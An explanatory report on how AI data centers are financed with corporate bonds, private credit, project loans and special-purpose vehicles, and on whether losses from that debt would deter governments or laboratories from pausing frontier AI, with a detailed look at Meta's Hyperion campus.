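# Debt-financed AI data centers and the risk that a pause triggers a credit crisis

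## How AI data centers came to be built with borrowed money

An AI data center is a building full of specialized computer chips, together with the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use these sites to train AI models and run them for customers. Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their construction out of their own income. Since then, both they and the smaller companies that build and rent out computing capacity have borrowed heavily.

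Some proposals for reducing the dangers of AI involve a pause, meaning a halt or cap on training, building or running frontier AI (the most capable models). A government could order a pause, or the leading laboratories could agree to one. Lenders have made loans that depend on the future use of data centers, and a pause would reduce that use. If enough payments stopped, the losses might damage the wider financial system, and a government that feared this might decide never to pause.

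### Who builds data centers and what they cost

Five American companies drive most of the demand: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They are called hyperscalers because they run computing on a very large scale for themselves and, in most cases, for paying cloud customers. They used to own most of their data centers, but now they also rent from property developers, infrastructure funds and real estate investment trusts (companies that own buildings and pass most of the income to shareholders). Data centers are also built by neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known. These specialist companies borrow to buy AI chips and rent out access to them.

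AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use much of the data centers' capacity but own little of it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, explains that the laboratories mostly rely on the hyperscalers' balance sheets to get this capacity. Lenders may hesitate to finance a building for a young company with no credit rating, but they will finance the same building if Microsoft signs the lease.

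Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion. It uses as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American households. The building costs about $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The remaining $5.6 billion goes to computing equipment, mainly racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion.

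So two-thirds of the money buys things that age quickly, though how quickly is disputed. The finance scholar Stefan Hepp says in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that faster chips displace GPUs every two or three years. The hyperscalers assume a working life of five or six years in their accounts, and the financial data company FactSet (2026) found that rental rates and second-hand prices were holding up well for chips launched three to six years earlier. FactSet attributed part of that to the current shortage of computing power, which a pause on running AI models would presumably end.

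Van Nieuwerburgh also projects that the whole American buildout will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. This would cover 183 gigawatts of capacity finished by 2032 (some $7.5 trillion at $41 billion a gigawatt) and early spending on another 118 gigawatts due later. In a March draft of the same paper, he projected $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year, and compared that with earlier booms. Railroads took about 2.4 percent of GDP a year from 1865 to 1890, the interstate highways 1.6 percent, and the telecom and fiber boom of 1996 to 2003 0.8 percent. The country had roughly 50 gigawatts of data centers installed when he wrote that draft.

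The $10.3 trillion is the projected cost of a pipeline of projects if developers complete all of it. Nobody has committed that sum, and most of the debt that would help pay for it does not exist yet. If the buildout goes roughly as he expects, there would therefore be much less debt outstanding during a pause in 2027 than during one in 2031.

### Why spending outgrew cash flow

Capital spending is money that goes into lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its ordinary activity, before capital spending. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, and a company with negative free cash flow has to draw down savings, sell shares or borrow.

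The five hyperscalers' capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Totals vary by source because some include leased equipment and others count only cash spending.

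In 2024, capital spending used up about half of the cash that the five biggest AI spenders' businesses generated, according to the economist Jason Furman in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026). Over the latest four quarters, it used up 95 percent. New borrowing paid for about 9 percent of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

The borrowing figures come from FactSet, which divided each year's rise in total debt by that year's capital spending. Saying that debt "paid for" part of the spending is shorthand, because borrowed and earned dollars go into the same account. The companies borrowed an amount equivalent to a third of their construction budget, even though their own cash was just enough to cover all of it, because they also had dividends, share buybacks and cash reserves to fund. The average hides large differences among the five companies.

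The gap opened because AI's costs come before its income. A company must buy the land, the power connection and the chips before it can sell any computing. FactSet adds that memory chips became scarce and expensive, and that each wave of larger models pushed the expected peak in spending later. Fast-growing revenue has not closed the gap. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion, but Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion because it put a record $51.4 billion into capital spending (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the same season, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

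The rating agency S&P projects that all six companies it counts as hyperscalers will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and will not recover before 2029, according to ChannelWise. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), a portfolio manager at the investment firm Invesco, expects free cash flow for the group to reach its low point in 2027, at about minus $200 billion.

The hyperscalers are not necessarily in trouble. Brill calculates that their debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Four of the five owe no more than about one year of such earnings, according to FactSet. The exception is Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI. In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest rating above "speculative grade", the class of borrowers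 that agencies consider more likely to default. The other four are short of cash mostly because of new construction, and they could stop starting new buildings. Borrowers with less other income to fall back on are more vulnerable.

### The kinds of debt

In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, predicted in *Financing the AI boom* that the builders would have to turn from cash flow to debt, with private lenders playing a fast-growing role. By October, a rising share of AI spending was financed by long-term debt and complex arrangements off the companies' balance sheets, according to their colleague Eren (2026) in *Building AI on credit*. The debt takes several forms, which differ mainly in where the money to repay the lender is supposed to come from.

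**Corporate bonds** are the simplest of these forms of debt. A company sells bonds to investors, pays interest for a number of years, and then returns the principal. Investors can trade the bonds among themselves. The hyperscalers' bonds are mostly unsecured, meaning that no particular building is pledged as collateral. The holder of an Amazon bond relies on the earnings of all Amazon's businesses, including groceries as well as AI.

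**Private credit** means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. The lender negotiates the terms directly with the borrower and usually keeps the loan. These loans rarely trade and often have no public rating, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much has been lent or what the loans are worth.

**Project loans** finance one facility. The lender has a claim on that facility and its rent, but normally little or no claim on the tenant's other income. These loans tend to fall due much sooner than corporate bonds, which creates refinancing risk, the danger that a borrower who has made every payment still cannot replace the loan when it matures.

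**Asset-backed securities** are claims on the income from a pool of leases or loans. A sponsor assembles the pool and sells the claims to investors, commonly in layers. The senior layer is paid first and the lowest layer last. The lowest layer also takes the first-loss position, meaning it absorbs losses before the others, so its buyers demand a higher return.

A **special-purpose vehicle** (SPV) is a separate company that exists to own one asset and borrow against it. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual steps. Investors, often with the hyperscaler as a minority partner, put in some of the money, and the vehicle borrows the rest to buy or build the data center. The hyperscaler then signs a long lease or a promise to buy the site's computing capacity, and sometimes adds a guarantee. The vehicle uses the hyperscaler's payments to repay its lenders, but most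 of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing".

Debt can fund much of such a project even when the tenant owes little. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft puts borrowing on buildings and power infrastructure at 70 to 80 percent of their value, which is typical of property lending. For the 200-megawatt campus above, that would mean borrowing around $2 billion against $2.6 billion of building and power equipment.

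Lenders in these deals watch the debt service coverage ratio especially closely. It is the cash available to pay debt divided by the payments due. Suppose a vehicle has $220 million a year left after running costs and owes $200 million a year in debt payments, which gives a ratio of 1.1. If the rent fell by a tenth and running costs stayed the same, the ratio would drop to about 1 or lower. Below 1, the borrower cannot cover its debt payments from income and must use reserves, call on a guarantee, find new money or default.

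A laboratory often pays a cloud company, which pays rent to a developer, and the developer uses that rent to pay its lenders. Each party in this lease chain depends on the one before it, and a lender at the far end may never have dealt with the laboratory whose work ultimately generates the money. Some lenders accept the chips themselves as collateral. In *AI Credit*, the rating agency KBRA cautions investors against judging such loans by the hardware alone. It says their quality depends more on how durable the cash flow is.

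### How much debt there is

Hepp has drawn up the most useful map of the whole. It divides the financing of AI infrastructure into five channels.

| Kind of debt | Approximate amount | What the lender mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520 billion | The company's entire income |
| Project and data center finance | $250 billion | Contracted payments from the tenants of particular sites |
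| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Income from the underlying assets |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Varies from loan to loan |
| Loans to specialist computing companies, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion | Customer contracts and the resale value of the collateral |

All of these figures are rounded. The first line is the most reliable because bond issues are public. The $200 billion for private credit is Hepp's own estimate, since nobody can observe the total. Hepp left out financing and guarantees from chip suppliers because no reliable measure of them exists. The five lines add up to about $1.07 trillion, but that total probably counts some debt twice, because private credit funds also lend to data center projects and to neoclouds.

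In its June 2026 annual report, the BIS complained that companies disclose little about the terms of data center leases and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset as collateral more than once (The Next Web, 2026).

Roughly half of the total debt is owed by some of the richest companies in the world, which earn large sums from advertising, software and shopping. Repayment of the other half depends much more on particular tenants, contracts and machines. This division matters more than the total for judging the effects of a pause, because a pause could leave a hyperscaler able to pay its bondholders while a developer or a neocloud ran short of money.

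Hyperscaler borrowing is also growing quickly. The hyperscalers sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, by Hepp's figures, and about $120 billion in 2025. By early November 2026, Goldman Sachs had counted $296 billion of new hyperscaler debt for the year and expected another $440 billion in 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). Forecasts have tended to be too low. Goldman had earlier predicted $250 billion for 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley projection that ordinary corporate debt would fund about $200 billion of the hyperscalers' computing needs from 2025 to 2028, and private credit about $800 billion. The hyperscalers have sold roughly twice that $200 billion since the start of 2025, though some of it may not have gone into AI.

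Private credit may yet catch up. In the same MarketWatch report, Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing in credit markets to rise 31 percent to about $685 billion in 2027, with almost all of the increase coming from private lenders, whose loans are the hardest for outsiders to see.

In addition to their debt, hyperscalers have signed leases for data centers they do not yet occupy. Accounting rules put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins, so until then it appears in a footnote. S&P counted about $675 billion of these commitments at the end of February 2026. The bond manager PIMCO later found $822 billion in the companies' quarterly filings. In early August, *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gave about $1.09 trillion of future lease payments, most of them on leases that had not started. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026)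 put the figure at about $1.3 trillion by late November, which would be nearly double S&P's count nine months earlier.

Adding this to the $1.07 trillion, for a total of well over $2 trillion, would be a mistake for two reasons. The lease figure is a sum of rents over many years (Oracle's new leases run for 15 to 19), not discounted to present value. And developers often use the rent they receive from hyperscalers to repay project loans, so adding the leases to the debt would count the same money twice. The lease figure is better read as a measure of how much borrowing by others depends on the hyperscalers' promises to pay rent.

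Those promises in turn rely on income that nobody has earned yet, which is the central claim of Hepp's working paper behind the map, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026). Long contracts raise the value of the companies that hold them, which lets those companies borrow more to build more capacity. If investors came to doubt the contracts, this process would reverse. In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, the finance professor Schmedders (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that projected AI revenue through 2030 falls $4.9 trillion short of what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return.

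### The argument in five premises

The claim that debt stands in the way of a pause can be stated as an argument with five premises:

1. Much of the debt depends on payments that a pause would cut.
2. The cut would outrun contracts and reserves, causing defaults.
3. The defaults would spread.
4. Authorities could not contain them at acceptable cost.
5. Foreseeing this, authorities would not pause.

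Whether the first premise holds depends on the kind of pause. Under a ban on training larger models, companies could still earn money from existing ones, but they could not earn money from models they were ordered to switch off. Such an order is no longer a remote possibility, since US lawmakers proposed in July 2026 to give the government authority to shut down the most powerful models. Hepp lists this sort of regulation among the things that could weaken demand for paid computing.

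A severe loss of AI income would not necessarily cause a default. A tenant may still owe rent on an idle building, a guarantor may have to cover a shortfall, and a borrower may have enough cash to keep making debt payments in the meantime. How long these protections would last depends on the wording of the contracts and the length of the pause.

The third premise concerns contagion, the spread of losses or funding trouble from one borrower or lender to others. Schmedders gives a reason to take it seriously, since investments that look separate often depend on the same few customers. If those customers cut their spending plans, many of the investments could lose value at once, even if the customers kept paying what they already owed. Hepp estimates credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion in a severe revaluation and expects them to fall mostly outside the banks, and Furman thinks a repeat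 of 2008 is unlikely. All three are writing about investors losing faith in AI, so applying their findings to a pause is an inference. An ordered halt could do more damage because it would hit many borrowers on the same day, or less because it might come with an end date, advance notice or public money.

The fourth premise covers the role of public money. Governments and central banks can offer a backstop, a promise to cover losses or supply cash if a borrower or a market fails. They could probably contain almost any failure of AI debt if they were willing to spend enough, so the dispute is over how much that would cost, who would pay, and whether officials could act in time.

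The fifth premise, unlike the others, is about what officials believe. Regulators might hold back from a pause that the financial system could have absorbed because they wrongly expected a crisis, or go ahead with a pause because they failed to see a real risk of one. Even if the first four premises are all true, a government might still choose to pause because it judged the danger from AI to be worse than a credit crisis.

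## Which payments each kind of pause would stop

A debt-financed data center depends on four kinds of payment. Customers pay laboratories and cloud companies to use AI models. Investors put money into the laboratories, partly to pay for future computing. Tenants pay rent on finished sites. Lenders pay out construction loans in installments, called draws, as the builder completes each stage, and they normally get that money back only after the building opens and a tenant starts paying.

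People have proposed or tried five kinds of pause. A construction ban forbids new data centers. A training cap limits new training runs, the long computations that give a model its abilities. Laboratories could agree on limits among themselves. A withdrawal order takes a particular model off the market. A halt on running models switches off every model above some level of ability, including those customers already use.

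| Kind of pause | Customer revenue | Investment in laboratories | Rent on finished sites | Construction draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction ban | Continues, but growth runs into a shortage of capacity | Weaker if the ban is long | Continues, and may rise on new leases | Stop wherever the ban applies |
| Training cap | Continues from existing models | Could dry up | Continues at first, in doubt later | Slow down as tenants need fewer new sites |
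| Limits agreed among laboratories | Continues | Depends on how long a limit holds the laboratories back | Continues | Little change unless the wait is long |
| Withdrawal of one model | Partly lost, partly moves to other models | Riskier, so more expensive | Continues | Little change |
| Halt on running advanced models | Mostly stops | Mostly stops | Still due, but tenants must pay it from reserves or other income | Probably stop |

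Only a halt on running models would cut current income by as much as the argument's first premise requires. Other kinds of pause would mostly threaten money that investors have not yet put in and rent that tenants do not yet owe. They could still cause defaults, because borrowers are relying on that money to repay much of today's debt, but borrowers would have more time to adjust.

Most of the table is inference, because nobody has capped training across the industry or switched off advanced models in general. But New York has blocked large new data centers, a US government order took two models off the market for less than three weeks, and OpenAI has paused some of its own training.

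### Construction bans

The broadest proposal is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), it would immediately stop construction across the United States, with no end date. Construction could resume only when national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, workers shared in the gains, and data centers did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, so chip suppliers would lose sales abroad as well as at home.

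Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. It covers expansions of existing sites and would make operators report every financial vehicle involved in a data center, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Those reports would show some of the off-balance-sheet debt that outsiders now struggle to count.

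In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a narrower pause, which stopped state environmental permits for a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Developers had by then asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). At $41 billion a gigawatt, those would cost almost $500 billion. But a request to connect does not mean a project has funding, and lenders rarely release construction money before a site has its permits. New York also had hardly any data centers before the order, as Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. The order therefore prevents future borrowing but does not affect most existing debt.

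Maine's legislature passed a similar ban, LD 307, which would have blocked data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, and the veto stood, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. In her veto letter, Mills (2026) wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. An exemption for projects already under way would also protect most lenders, because the ban would then apply only to sites on which they had not yet lent much.

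Without such an exemption, a pause would do the most harm to half-built sites. The sponsors' announcements don't make clear whether the federal bill would treat them as new. If it did, loan draws would stop while the building was unfinished and had no paying tenant, and interest would keep accruing on the money already lent. Some of the lenders would be banks. The Decoder describes a $38 billion loan package for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin tied to Oracle. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to sell parts of it to other investors, and some banks reportedly offered their loans at a discount. A ban would make such loans even harder to sell.

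A ban would also delay rent, because tenants normally start paying only when a site is ready. Developers' lenders are counting on the about $1.3 trillion that hyperscalers have promised for sites they do not yet occupy. But the hyperscalers would be less short of cash while they could not build, so their bondholders might be better off.

Owners of finished data centers might also benefit. If demand for AI kept growing while supply stood still, they could charge more when leases came up for renewal and refinance their loans more easily. For the first year or two, laboratories could still train and run models on the roughly 50 gigawatts of data centers already installed in the United States, so they would have good reason to keep paying for them. Koopman and Frazier argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI", because computing is the foundation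 of AI development, and over several years that is largely right.

### Training caps

In 2023 more than 31,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. OpenAI came closer to a training pause in August 2026, after finding that its upcoming model Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. For two weeks it stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

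The pause did not remove any existing product. But Anthropic said in the same month that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. If only one laboratory stops training, it risks losing customers and investors to those that continue, and a cap on every laboratory would remove this risk.

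Under a longer cap, a laboratory could keep paying for its computing as long as income from existing models covered its costs. Anthropic's income did so in the first half of 2026, when it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document that Anthropic filed before its share sale, puts its cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion. Customers were in effect paying for training as well as the service they received. A laboratory whose income fell short of its costs would need investors' money just to pay its current bills.

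The $8.945 billion computing bill combines training and serving customers, so how much computing a cap would free is uncertain. Anthropic would have about $3 billion of computing to put to other uses every six months if training took a third of the total, and about $6 billion if it took two-thirds. In either case, its revenue would still exceed the whole bill.

The split matters more to companies that rent out chips. Much of the hardware that trains models can also run them, so a laboratory would probably use idle capacity to serve customers or try to rent it to someone else. If laboratories released more capacity than customers wanted, rental prices would fall. Lower prices might not affect owners with long fixed contracts for years, but they would immediately affect a neocloud that had to find new customers during the cap. The resale value of its chips could fall too.

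The larger danger from a training cap comes later. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years (an assumption made only to show the scale), that would be $80 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and it also has to cover salaries and other costs. To keep those commitments, Anthropic has to grow or find new investors.

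A cap could interfere with both. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. Investors who put in money because of that plan would have reason to withhold further money if a government forbade it. Revenue might still grow for some time as more businesses adopted existing models. But if only the United States imposed the cap, foreign competitors could catch up. In July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that performed almost as well as the leading American ones. Hepp, in Chicago Booth, counts such releases among the things that could weaken demand for paid AI computing.

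Lenders would probably expect a training cap to make laboratories more likely to miss rent payments, and they might refuse to finance new training campuses well before any laboratory missed one. A cap could therefore slow construction even without a law against building.

### Limits agreed among laboratories

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. Each step up would require safeguards first, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their proposal is a series of checkpoints, and no payments would stop if the laboratories had adequate safeguards ready at each one.

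If the safeguards were not ready, the agreement would work like a training cap of unknown length. This is awkward for lenders because a borrower can work out how much cash it needs to survive a one-year pause, but not one that lasts until researchers solve a safety problem. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has the same drawback, since its pause would last until Congress acted.

Leaders of AI labs have been more willing to slow down together than alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar statement in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in Anthropic's share filing. Safety aside, companies have a financial reason to set this condition. A company that pauses alone still has to pay its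 computing bills while its rivals improve their products, but if all of them pause, none gains a better model that could win customers from the others.

An agreement would also let the laboratories choose the timing. They could postpone new leases and arrange longer loans before a limit took effect, which a sudden government order would not allow. But a company that chose to stop may have a weaker case for escaping its leases than one acting under an order.

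### Orders to withdraw a particular model

The US government has already restricted access to AI models once. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

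In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the damage by comparing its predictions from before and after the order. Its central forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The forecast for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose slightly because it ran on models the order did not affect.

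Fundraising looked more vulnerable. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. It also lowered the bottom of its range for the company's market value 90 days after going public from $750 billion to $627 billion, though the middle of the range rose for unrelated reasons. After the government lifted the ban, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected during the ban.

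These are one company's forecasts, and the case was mild. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. An order against a model that businesses had been building into their products for a year would cost more revenue. Even then, some revenue would survive, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older Opus models, which cost half as much ($25 per million units of output text, against $50), or to a competitor.

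When customers switch to other laboratories, those laboratories earn the money and need the computing, so rent across the industry may hardly change. A lender whose loan depends on one laboratory has less protection. A large customer can leave quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June, after a dispute over military use that began before the June order.

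In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, partly because the Commerce Department had to use an export law to act against Anthropic. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, such incidents include loss of human control and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The department could begin by limiting how fast a model runs, how much computing it uses or who has access. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

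The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Orders under the bill could cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The government apparently could not have issued one against Fable 5, which was too new to have earned anything the year before. Because these orders would fall on models that already brought in substantial revenue, the mild effects of the June order are a poor guide to their effects.

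The European Commission has a comparable power. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. An order limited to Europe would leave revenue from the rest of the world intact if the company could identify its European customers. Anthropic shut its models off everywhere in June because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Tom's Hardware. Checking which country a customer is in should be easier than checking nationality.

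Withdrawal orders could also add up to an industry-wide halt on new models. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have some weakness, so a government that applied the June standard to all of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was defending its own product, but its reasoning is sound if regulators treat any narrow way around a safeguard as grounds for withdrawal. The effect on lenders would resemble that of a training cap, because developers would keep earning money from old models but could not sell new ones.

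### A halt on running advanced models

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could bring about a general halt only by ordering systems to shut down one by one. To act faster, a government would need a new law or emergency powers, and it would also have to define "advanced". If it used the bill's training-cost threshold of $100 million, customers could still use smaller models for simple work. The revenue saved would depend on how good and how cheap the permitted models were.

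If the service stopped, a laboratory would lose its income from the forbidden models but still have to pay its bills. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are binding, but its customers can leave at any time. He was writing about the risk of weak demand. A halt would have the same effect by cutting off every affected customer at once, and none could move to a rival's advanced model.

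Anthropic could keep paying from its reserves for a while. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before its November share sale. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, that would last about seven years if it spent money on nothing else. At $80 billion a year, the illustrative figure for its future commitments, it would last less than 20 months. But Anthropic might choose not to spend the money on machines it could not use. Its shareholders might prefer to negotiate with creditors, or stop paying, while it still had cash to protect.

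Some debt depends directly on that choice. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up an SPV to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Chicago Booth, the SPV repays its lenders from Anthropic's lease payments, and if those stopped, it would have to rely on selling the chips and on a guarantee from their supplier.

New investors would be unlikely to fill the gap unless they expected the halt to end soon. Developers would have trouble finding tenants for unfinished sites, and lenders would look for grounds to stop paying out loan draws. The hyperscalers would lose their own AI revenue and payments from the laboratories that rent their computing, but most could still pay rent from their other businesses. Neoclouds would be in more trouble because some of their customers would have just lost most of their revenue.

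## How rent payments support data center bonds

Leases, guarantees and reserves can keep lenders paid after an AI company loses income. The argument's second premise is that a pause would cut income by more than these protections could cover. The best-documented deal for testing that premise is Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, mostly with borrowed money.

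### How the Hyperion deal works

Meta began construction alone in December 2024. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and kept 20 percent. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds to a small group of investors, about 90 percent of the project's value, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates at roughly $30 billion. According to Meta (2025), the budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. It does not list chips, so the bondholders depend less on the price of used hardware than lenders who take chips as collateral.

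Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest and repays the principal in stages until May 2049. Refinancing risk is low because no large balance will come due at the end.

Meta will be the only tenant. Its leases start in 2029 and can run for 20 years, but Meta can give up some or all of the campus every four years, which suits it because it replaces its chips about that often. Lenders want a steady income until 2049, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed floor when Meta leaves. The guarantee helped start a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

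Meta has to provide either rent or a guarantee until the last of the debt falls due in 2049. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years, which include all four dates on which Meta can leave early: 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. If Meta renews in 2045, it owes rent until 2049.

### How much income and value Hyperion could lose

Schmedders, citing Van Nieuwerburgh, puts the cash available for Beignet's debt payments at $1.12 for every $1 due. That income could fall by 12 cents, or 10.7 percent, and still cover the payments. The $1.12 figure may be less reliable than it looks, because MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned online guide to the deal, traces it to a secondhand account of an S&P report.

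The 1.12 ratio is plausible, based on a rough check against Meta's accounts. In its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta put the rent for the first lease terms at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Beignet repaid its debt in equal yearly payments over 20 years, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year. Rent would then be about 1.2 times debt payments, before running costs and any income due to Meta as part-owner. On the same assumption, a ratio of 1.12 would leave Beignet a margin of about $300 million a year above its debt payments.

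The margin on the property's value is just as thin. If a $30.4 billion campus carries $27.3 billion of debt, a fall of just over 10 percent in its value leaves it worth less than the debt. The borrower could keep making payments and avoid default, but lenders could no longer recover all their money by selling the campus.

This margin should widen as Beignet repays its debt. With equal yearly payments, Beignet would owe about $24 billion by 2033. The campus could then lose about a fifth of its original value before it was worth less than the debt. A long pause could easily reduce the value of a campus built for AI by more than that.

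Income from a single tenant is unlikely to fall by 10 percent, though. If Meta stopped paying altogether, the coverage ratio would drop from 1.12 to zero. Income could fall by less if Meta gave up only part of the campus. MTS reports 11 leases, one for each building. If the rents were equal, losing one building would cut income by 9 percent and leave the ratio at about 1.02. Losing two would lower it to 0.92, and Beignet would need money from the guarantee or a sale.

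### Why Meta would still have to pay

Beignet's income will come from Meta's rent, which Meta would normally owe on a finished building even if it had switched off every machine inside. Both margins would matter a great deal if Beignet's income depended instead on what the computers earned.

Meta could afford four years of rent on the Hyperion data center, which would take less than 25% of its advertising revenue from the first quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $55.0 billion of Meta's $56.3 billion revenue that quarter. A ban on training or selling advanced models would not affect most of this advertising revenue, though a ban broad enough to cover the AI systems that help choose advertisements might.

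Meta also could not leave quickly. If a one-year pause began in 2027, it would end before Meta owed any rent. If a longer pause began in 2030, Meta would have to pay for idle buildings until 2033.

Meta might then leave, especially if a training cap had reduced its need for computing. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a company with too much capacity may keep the buildings it owns and give up the ones it rents. Meta will have that choice at Hyperion, because it is expanding the campus to five gigawatts, at a cost of more than $50 billion, and owns the expansion outright (Quartz, 2026).

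If Meta left, the guarantee would replace the rent. Suppose that in 2033 the guaranteed floor was $25 billion and Beignet owed $24 billion. (The floor starts at about $28 billion and declines on a schedule that is not public.) If the campus sold for $10 billion, Meta would owe the $15 billion difference. If the pause had made the campus worthless, Meta would owe the full $25 billion. In either case, the lenders would be repaid in full and Meta would bear the loss in value.

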